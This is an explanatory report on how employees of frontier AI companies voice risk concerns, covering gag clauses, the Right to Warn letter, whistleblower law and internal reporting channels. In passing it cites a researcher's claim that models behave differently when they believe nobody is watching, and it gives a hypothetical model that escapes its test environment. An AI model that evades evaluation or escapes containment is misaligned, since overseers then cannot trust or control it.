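# How AI company staff can express views on risk separately from official company positions

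## Why staff views and company positions differ, and what keeps staff silent

Some people who work at companies developing advanced AI think the technology is more dangerous than their employer says publicly, while others think it is less so. This difference arises mostly at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff there see test results, security incidents and unreleased models that outsiders learn about late or never, so governments, journalists and independent researchers have good reason to want their opinion. Outsiders mostly hear the official position, which is what the company says through executives, spokespeople and policy staff authorized to speak for it. Employees act in a personal capacity when they speak or sign statements as individuals and name their employer only for identification,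 if at all.

Executives also use the distinction between personal views and company positions. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* addresses questions about Leading the Future, a political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have supported. OpenAI says that people who engage in this way "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", and that no outside political group represents the company's views.

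### How a company arrives at its position

Usually, senior leaders decide the substance of an official position, lawyers remove statements that could create liability, communications staff choose the wording, and policy staff adapt the result to what lawmakers are considering. Some companies also hire people to think further ahead. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team working on its frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

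All of these people have to weigh pressures that a researcher can ignore. In September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public. They also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause development, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. These pressures have a good deal of influence on what a company will say about a model's danger, even though they are irrelevant to how dangerous the model is.

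Staff views and company positions also serve different purposes. A researcher who gives a personal view is offering an estimate. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. A spokesperson who repeated that figure on the company's behalf would immediately have to explain what the company intended to do about the risk.

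Even so, executives often share some of their staff's concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's, have both publicly warned of serious harm. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to delays it had already accepted in training a recent model. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Both sides accept that the danger is real, but they differ over how much speed and revenue the companies should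 give up for safety, and whether executives will actually do so.

Staff can also be less worried than the company. Some of the insiders in Mills's report thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, retold the same interviews but described the optimists as thinking humanity will always be able to outsmart its models, a stronger claim than Mills reported. A researcher who holds either version of the optimists' view may well be less worried than Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly.

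Employees also don't all want more caution than management does. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* interprets this as a preference for working at an ordinary start-up whose shares would make employees rich. That may be right, but the signatures don't show whether employees acted out of interest in money, loyalty or fear that the company would fall apart.

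Staff opinion also influences the official position. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI researchers and employees claimed some credit for moving the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Its spokesperson instead said that the company's positions follow what it sees in its own technology. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

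### Three kinds of speech

An employee with something to say about risk can do one of three things, and contracts and managers treat them quite differently.

One option for staff is to state an opinion based on public information. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did this in September 2026 when she said that AI companies needed to slow down. She didn't need confidential information to say this, and readers can weigh her statement against published evidence.

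Another is to disclose confidential information, such as an unpublished test result or incident details. Any employee who told Mills how unreleased models behaved in internal tests probably disclosed such information, which would help explain why her sources are anonymous.

Staff can also disagree inside the company. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future, more capable AI systems. When he resigned in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. Staff can freely use confidential material in internal disagreements because their listeners already have access to it. The weakness is that they may have to complain to the people they are complaining about.

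| Kind of speech | Usual audience | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion based on public information | The public, regulators, colleagues | Contract, if it forbids criticism; lost equity, if the contract ties shares to silence; damage to a career |
| Disclosure of confidential information | The board, a regulator, an outside evaluator; sometimes the public | Contract; dismissal; lost equity; a lawsuit |
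| Disagreement inside the company | Colleagues, managers, the board | Dismissal; lost influence or promotion |

Real cases do not always fit one category. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the company also held against him that he had told a think tank and a friend that he thought advanced AI would probably become a government project. TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* examines his account with open sympathy. If his account is complete, OpenAI held both an opinion and a disclosure against him. Employees who watch such a case learn that the employer decides, after they have spoken, whether they expressed an opinion or disclosed information.

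People can also infer unstated information from an opinion. When a safety researcher with access to unreleased models says "I am worried", listeners reasonably wonder what the researcher has seen. So journalists seek out such remarks, and a communications department may be nervous even about a post that reveals nothing confidential.

### What holds people back

Money is one restraint on staff who want to speak. Much of an employee's pay at these companies comes as equity. In a 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Kelsey Piper described OpenAI exit agreements under which departing employees could lose even vested shares if they refused a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. VentureBeat reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he gave up his equity to speak.

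Fear for their reputation has kept staff silent even where no contract required it. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned in September 2026, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The message gives Leahy's account some support, because it suggests that staff who said nothing in public did have opinions and shared them with each other.

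Fear of punishment can also silence staff who have not been punished, which is known as a chilling effect. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that the company's communications had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang added that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, without learning why. OpenAI disputes this account. But if staff cannot tell which act led to a colleague's dismissal, it is safest for them to avoid anything similar.

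These restraints affect some staff more than others. Curi describes elite researchers with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars who criticise company strategy on X under what she calls "largely freewheeling" policies. Dismissal is much less of a threat to a scientist whom every rival would hire than to a junior engineer, or a policy analyst whose next job depends on a reference. The staff who speak publicly are therefore probably more often those with less to lose.

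### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known attempt to change these conditions is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that thirteen people published on 4 June 2024. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and earlier at Anthropic. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Nanda was therefore the only one of the five signatories still working at a frontier developer who gave his name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

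The signatories argued that AI companies know much that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise the companies effectively, the signatories argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements (contract terms that forbid sharing non-public information) let those employees complain only to the company itself.

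A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that troubled the signatories came from lawful conduct. For example, a developer that cuts the safety testing of a new model from months to days breaks no law if no statute requires the testing. An employee who reports the cut may then not be protected, however dangerous the model is. Laws passed since 2024 have closed part of this gap.

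The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. This would free opinion from contractual restraint.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. "Verifiably" matters here, since a promise of anonymity from the employer is worth little to someone who fears the employer.
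3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff past and present may raise such concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should keep the freedom to go to the public.

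The fourth is the most demanding for an employer because it would excuse some breaches of confidence. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and a company will seldom agree about that when a disclosure is at issue.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. As described there, neither gave staff a route to a regulator or an independent body. The dispute has since spread beyond OpenAI and beyond former employees. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, important staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling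 with our lives'*.

### The case for candour and the employers' case

Hilton gave perhaps the clearest reason for wanting staff to speak. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*, he wrote that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping them, but employees do. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin adds that events may move too fast for legislation, and that staff have leverage because companies fear they will leave if they conclude they are working for the bad guys. Wiblin writes as an advocate, but Curi reports the sort of result he has in mind: Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that researchers had criticised.

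Employers have real interests in keeping some information confidential. The Right to Warn signatories conceded one of these, the protection of trade secrets, in their third principle. Training methods, for example, are very valuable to competitors. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what external evaluators may publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Employers also have security concerns, because an exact account of how a model got past its safeguards would help anyone who wanted to repeat the method, even as it informed the public.

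Trust within teams is harder to measure and may matter more. After the October 2026 dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A loss of trust could also harm safety, because researchers who expect colleagues to pass on their findings will share less and managers will restrict access, leaving fewer people inside the company able to notice a danger. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claim that the three researchers breached its trust. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate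 interest. OpenAI referred to a breach beyond what their letter described, but kept the details private.

A company also risks having one employee's view mistaken for its own. Ball had promised to keep publishing his opinions after he joined OpenAI. Within weeks, a senior administration official and a key adviser were attacking his views on regulation, and Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) described a threat to the company's relationship with the government. According to SmarterX, OpenAI answered that his role concerned research, not lobbying. That is a weak distinction for someone whose job includes shaping frontier policy, and officials had some reason to read his essays as a sign of what OpenAI wanted. An engineer's posts about extinction risk are easier to distinguish from the company's position, though perhaps not for a reader who sees only the employer's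 name in a headline.

### Insiders can be wrong

Insiders can misread the evidence they have access to. Some of Mills's sources thought the control problem could be fixed and others doubted it, and they cannot all be right. Knowing how to train a model is also a different skill from forecasting how models will affect the world in ten years. And because the people who speak out are self-selected, two dozen worried sources show that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic are worried, but tell us little about how common that worry is among colleagues who never contacted a reporter.

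Platformer complained that the Right to Warn signatories offered little that readers could check. The accompanying press coverage contained one specific allegation, from Kokotajlo, who said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer also noted the obvious explanation, that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. That may well be true, but readers still can't tell whether the signatories had damning evidence, because employees with only a bad feeling would write much the same letter.

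Some insider claims avoid this difficulty because other people can investigate them. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Wright quotes, said in September 2026 that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. An outside team with enough access to the models could look for evidence of that without relying on Selsam's word or OpenAI's, whereas Hubinger's 10 per cent is a judgement that no experiment will settle.

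## Contract terms that forbid criticism of the employer

A confidentiality agreement protects an employer's information, while a non-disparagement clause protects its reputation and can forbid criticism that reveals nothing secret. A researcher who praises a new model but reveals its unpublished score on a safety test breaks a confidentiality agreement without disparaging anyone. A defendant in a defamation case can win by proving that the statement was true, but truth is usually no defence for someone who promised not to criticise.

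News reports often confuse bans on criticism with secrecy agreements. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* uses "NDA", the usual abbreviation for a secrecy agreement, to describe a ban on criticism. A company can drop such a ban and still protect all its secrets, which is roughly what the Right to Warn signatories asked for in their first principle. Readers who confuse the two may think that staff who object to the ban want permission to leak.

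### When staff sign, and clauses that hide themselves

An employee's bargaining position depends partly on when the employer asks for these promises. New employees may sign the clause without noticing it in a stack of standard documents. An employer can also attach the clause to a grant of equity, so that the shares depend on continued silence. When an employee leaves, the employer can offer severance pay in exchange for the promise, and the employee can decline.

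A severance clause that forbids criticism can be reasonable. A company and a manager who part after a quarrel may both want to keep it private, particularly if the clause is mutual, meaning that the company also promises not to criticise the manager. The case for the clause is much weaker when the employee gets nothing new in return, or when the criticism concerns a risk to people who were not party to the agreement.

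Some agreements also forbid any mention of their own terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, reproduces a provision from OpenAI's exit agreement under which the employee must "now and forever" keep the terms "completely confidential". According to the report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that Willison quotes, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Outsiders then cannot tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who has promised not to voice any. People who have signed also cannot warn colleagues about what they will be asked to sign on their last day.

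The "canaries" in the post's title are a way around this. Former employees with no such obligation can safely say so, as Cullen O'Keefe did after leaving OpenAI's policy staff. If enough people do this, silence becomes evidence of an obligation, though only weak evidence about any one person, who may simply dislike talking about a former employer in public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI presented its agreement when people left, as with severance, but the pressure to sign came from the risk of losing pay they had already earned. Staff received equity as profit participation units, which gave them a share of future profits and vested, or became theirs, after a set period of work. According to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employment contract required departing staff to sign a "general release" or give up even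 vested units. A general release is commonly understood as a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, but the one OpenAI then supplied also contained the lifelong ban on criticism.

The post argues that this may never have been a valid contract, because the two sides had not agreed on the same thing. An employee who agrees to sign a general release has no reason to expect it to ban criticism. The post concedes that most American employers can change the terms of a job at any time, since workers have no right to keep the job and receive continued employment in exchange for accepting the new terms. That power would not have helped OpenAI much with people who were already leaving. However, the argument comes from a forum post, and OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them.

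Departing employees who refused to sign risked losing most of the value of their equity. Piper's second report, on 22 May 2024, described documents that gave some of them seven days to sign. It also described OpenAI's power to exclude former staff from organised sales of its equity. Because the company was privately held, former staff had almost no other way to turn their units into cash, so OpenAI could make a holding nearly worthless without cancelling it.

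Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He told Piper that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. The New York Times reported that he stood to lose equity worth roughly $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo wrote that this was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much to stay free to criticise a former employer, especially before they know whether they will want to.

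Piper published her first report on 17 May 2024. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper's second report made his denial harder to believe, because it described company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading them closely. His statement that OpenAI had never cancelled any equity is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company seldom has to carry out such a threat when nearly everyone signs.

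Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause was mutual. Jacob Hilton, later one of the named Right to Warn signatories, then said publicly that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity, and that his agreement had forbidden him to disclose its existence. His statement is good evidence that the agreement kept at least one person from discussing it. It is much harder to establish how many others stayed quiet about safety because of it, partly because OpenAI's confidentiality terms still applied after the release.

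### What Anthropic acknowledged

After the OpenAI disclosures, users of the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had similar agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

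McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people raising safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, replied that his own agreement had been entirely clear and had forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had released him from it by then.

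Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's, because a worker who refused to sign lost a severance payment but kept their shares. But Nanda had signed the Right to Warn letter only a month earlier, and few of its readers could have known that he had promised not to criticise one of the companies it concerned. Anthropic answered that it would not enforce the clause over safety concerns, but a former employee who criticised the company's lobbying, for example, would have had to work out whether that counted.

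### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

The same kind of term came to light in Britain two years later. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military work. On 21 October, he posted on X a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he complained it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, which are reports that whistleblower law shields from retaliation. Kirsch said he had raised the matter with the company in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

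On the day of Kirsch's post, the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just resigned. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that she nevertheless told the BBC that the company's growing push into military systems made her ashamed to work there, and that staff felt watched and feared for their careers. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

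*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes an engineer who joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, then learned of Project Nimbus, a cloud contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. In April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation letter argued that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do net harm. Her objections had little to do with secrets, since the existence of both contracts was public and the rest was moral and political judgement, so only a ban on criticism would cover most of what she said.

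Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and spoke to two current employees. According to NDTV's summary of that report, the two spoke anonymously because they feared action from the company. One said that disclosures by staff are often the only way the public finds out about harms from the technology.

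Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new hires. New hires may therefore criticise Google after they leave, but nothing in the statement indicates that they may do so while they work there, so The A.V. Club overstates the change when it describes it as removing the agreement from new contracts. Existing contracts stay as they are, and IBTimes UK notes that Google did not say whether it would amend them. Staff wanted an amendment for legal certainty.

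Their request is reasonable because an amended contract would leave much less to argue about than an executive's internal message, which later management could withdraw or interpret narrowly. If an employee relies on that message and speaks after leaving, an English court may stop Google from going back on the assurance, but the former employee would have to win that argument in a dispute with the company.

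| Company | Where the clause appeared | What refusing would cost | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exit agreements | Vested equity | Released former staff in May 2024, except from mutual clauses |
| Anthropic | Severance agreements; some contracts outside the US | Severance pay | Began removing the terms in June 2024; said it would not enforce them over safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | UK employment contracts and a confidentiality agreement | Probably the job; no link to equity reported | Said it would not enforce the clause against leavers; dropped the post-employment ban for new hires only |

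### The British rule: section 43J

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it purports to stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. It covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and it applies whether or not the agreement mentions it. The missing exemption in Kirsch's agreement therefore didn't take away any of his legal rights, but it could still mislead a reader who didn't know the statute.

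The words "in so far as" also limit section 43J, which voids only the part of a clause that would block a protected disclosure. To qualify, a disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of a list of failures, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. Disclosures to the press have to meet further conditions. An engineer who reports that a named system endangered people on a particular date has a good chance of protection. Saying that the company has lost its way probably discloses no information in the legal sense, so section 43J would not void a ban on that remark.

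Warnings about future AI risk do not fit neatly into these cases. The Act covers dangers that are "likely" to arise, and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely", in a neighbouring part of the same list, as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would therefore have trouble relying on that estimate alone. Evidence of a danger that already exists, such as a model that has repeatedly escaped its test environment, would give the researcher a stronger case.

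### American rules: the SEC and the labour board

American law also limits these clauses piecemeal. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, bars anyone from hindering a person who wants to report a possible violation of securities law to SEC staff. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The SEC has also penalised companies for the wording of their agreements alone. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped from reporting. The rule covers private companies too, and in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over its separation agreements.

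In July 2024, the Washington Post published details of a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements:

- banned disparagement without exempting reports of securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff disclosed confidential information to federal authorities;
- made staff give up the financial awards that the SEC pays to whistleblowers;
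- required staff to tell the company if they had been in contact with regulators.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This addresses the first allegation, at least for the future, but it is less clear whether the reply answers the other three, which concern different terms. A letter to the SEC is only an accusation, and the agency does not usually reveal whether it is investigating.

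Even a successful complaint would free only a narrow kind of speech. Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about securities law, and gives no right to speak to a newspaper. A safety concern is covered only if it also involves a securities issue, such as misleading investors about a model's risks.

American labour law goes further in one respect. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board considered severance agreements that a Michigan hospital had offered to eleven furloughed workers. It held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering an agreement whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms would make workers give up their rights under the Act. The ruling overturned two 2020 decisions that were more favourable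 to employers.

The decision has become less secure since then. In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the finding against the hospital but took no position on the Board's change of doctrine. In February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. *McLaren Macomb* was still Board precedent at the start of 2026, but appointments in December 2025 had given the Board a Republican majority, which makes a reversal more likely.

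Even if the doctrine survives, it would cover only some AI workers and some of what they want to say. The Act excludes supervisors and managers, including many senior researchers. It also offers little protection for attacks on an employer's product that are unrelated to working conditions. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had distributed leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A group of engineers who complain about retaliation against colleagues has a much better claim than an engineer who writes alone that a model is dangerous. A federal bill would bar employers from making AI staff waive whistleblower rights, but it is not yet law.

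### Whether an unenforceable clause still silences people

One DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime ban would hold up in court, and concluded that its purpose must then be "to basically intimidate people". But companies also copy old templates without much thought, so intimidation may not have been the purpose. A rough calculation helps show the clause's effect, whatever its purpose. Suppose that an employer sues with probability *p*, that defending the case costs the critic an unrecoverable amount *C*, and that the critic loses with probability *q* and then owes *D*. The expected cost of speaking is *p*(*C* + *qD*). If the clause is certainly void, *q* is zero, but the critic still faces an expected cost of *pC*. English courts usually order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, though seldom all of them. In the United States, each side normally pays its own.

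Suppose an employee who criticises the company has a 2 per cent chance of being sued, and a lawsuit would leave them with £150,000 in unrecovered costs. These figures are invented but plausible, and they give an expected cost of £3,000. That would hardly stop a well-paid engineer who considered only the expected cost, but most people also think about the bad case, in which they spend two years and much of their savings fighting one of the richest companies in the world over a remark that benefited everyone else more than it benefited them.

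The critic can rarely be sure that *q* is zero, either. *McLaren Macomb* may not last, and section 43J depends on how a tribunal classifies a particular sentence. Even sympathetic readers of OpenAI's agreement disagreed about what it meant. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* originally interpreted the agreement's non-interference provision as banning anything that might harm the company's business. Hilton, who had signed such an agreement, thought the provision prohibited only stealing business relationships, and the amended post says he might be right. A cautious person who is unsure which reading is correct will tend to follow the broader one.

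An invalid clause is much more powerful when equity depends on it. Google would have to sue a former employee to enforce its ban, and would attract bad publicity by doing so. OpenAI could have cancelled a former employee's units or blocked their sale without going to court, and the former employee would have had to sue to reverse this. Even with an excellent case, that person could have gone years without the money while paying lawyers.

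The best general evidence comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a competitor. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used survey data on about 11,500 American workers. Workers with non-competes moved to competitors less often, even in states whose courts do not enforce the clauses, and many cited the clause as a reason for turning down an offer. Their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit helped predict whether they cited it. The study is correlational, and changing jobs is a different decision from criticising an employer, but the mechanism is the same one the DeepMind employee described.

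The DeepMind case gives mixed evidence on whether the clause keeps people quiet. Kirsch and Liguori both spoke despite it, and neither has reported being sued. Some of their colleagues did not know they had signed it until after Liguori's interview, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then. The two employees who talked to the Washington Post hid their names, but they still worked at Google and could have lost their jobs for criticising it whatever their contracts said. The clause matters most to people who have left or are about to leave, because once they have no job to lose, the contract may be the main thing stopping them from speaking.

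## Channels for disagreement inside the company

When employees raise a concern with their employer, the result depends on who receives the report, whether anyone can trace it to them, who investigates it and whether the company has to respond. OpenAI has published the most complete policy on these points, so its process is the easiest to follow.

### A safety concern at OpenAI

An OpenAI engineer who believes a team has cut short the safety tests on a model about to launch can report this under the company's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026. OpenAI also accepts reports from other employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to it. The policy does not list former staff, except in the European Union, where an appendix protects them if the law requires it. This gap is awkward because seven of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories were former OpenAI employees.

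OpenAI would like the engineer to start with her own team, since judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. If she is uncomfortable with that, or it doesn't resolve her concern, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The company says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous filer, and Compliance can send her questions through the line without learning her name. But if only four people knew about the shortened tests, the details in her report may identify her. She could leave them out, though OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

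OpenAI's next steps depend on whether it treats the report as a misconduct case or an "AI safety concern". In a misconduct case, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The filer should get an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. If the allegations are serious, OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee.

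For a safety concern, Compliance consults subject experts and tries to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, it can take no further action. Otherwise, it may take the concern to senior leadership, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the filer when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

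The engineer might argue that her report should be handled as a misconduct report because the team broke the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. But the policy lists non-compliance with the framework as a safety concern, and only "intentional violations" of company policies on AI safety count as misconduct, so she would probably have to show that the team knew it was breaking the rules. If executives had shortened the tests deliberately and with all the facts, Compliance could properly conclude that the right people had decided. A company can't reopen every decision that an employee dislikes, but many worried staff object specifically to informed decisions to accept a risk.

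She also has no right to put her case to the board herself. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, but found no appeal procedure and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for a filer who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI also found it unclear how independent Compliance is of the legal department and executives.

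OpenAI tells staff that they may report to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without informing the company first. This permission doesn't cover reports to journalists, and the company lists leaks to the media among its examples of misconduct.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

Anthropic has published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), separate, unpublished policies cover violations of law and ordinary misconduct. In the version AIWI described, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, but reports about his own conduct went to Anthropic's president.

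Anthropic has since given staff more choice over who receives their reports. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) posted a revision that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, commits the company to offering an alternative recipient, with at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This improves on the earlier arrangement but doesn't guarantee an independent director, since chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, have both sat on the board.

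Anthropic's board also hears more than OpenAI's. The company promises it quarterly updates on all reports of possible non-compliance, including those that investigators did not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly. On paper, these rules give managers less discretion to suppress a complaint. Anthropic makes a weaker promise to the person who filed the report. It commits to investigate promptly and document its findings, but the scaling policy sets no deadline for telling the filer anything.

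The main weakness of this channel is that it covers only breaches of Anthropic's scaling policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has nothing to report. When the company relaxes a commitment, fewer acts count as breaches, however dangerous they are. Anthropic also runs a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, but it describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous.

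Staff also need information to spot a breach. Anthropic used to promise its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. These are fair reasons, but the change leaves fewer people able to check the company's most sensitive claims.

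### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

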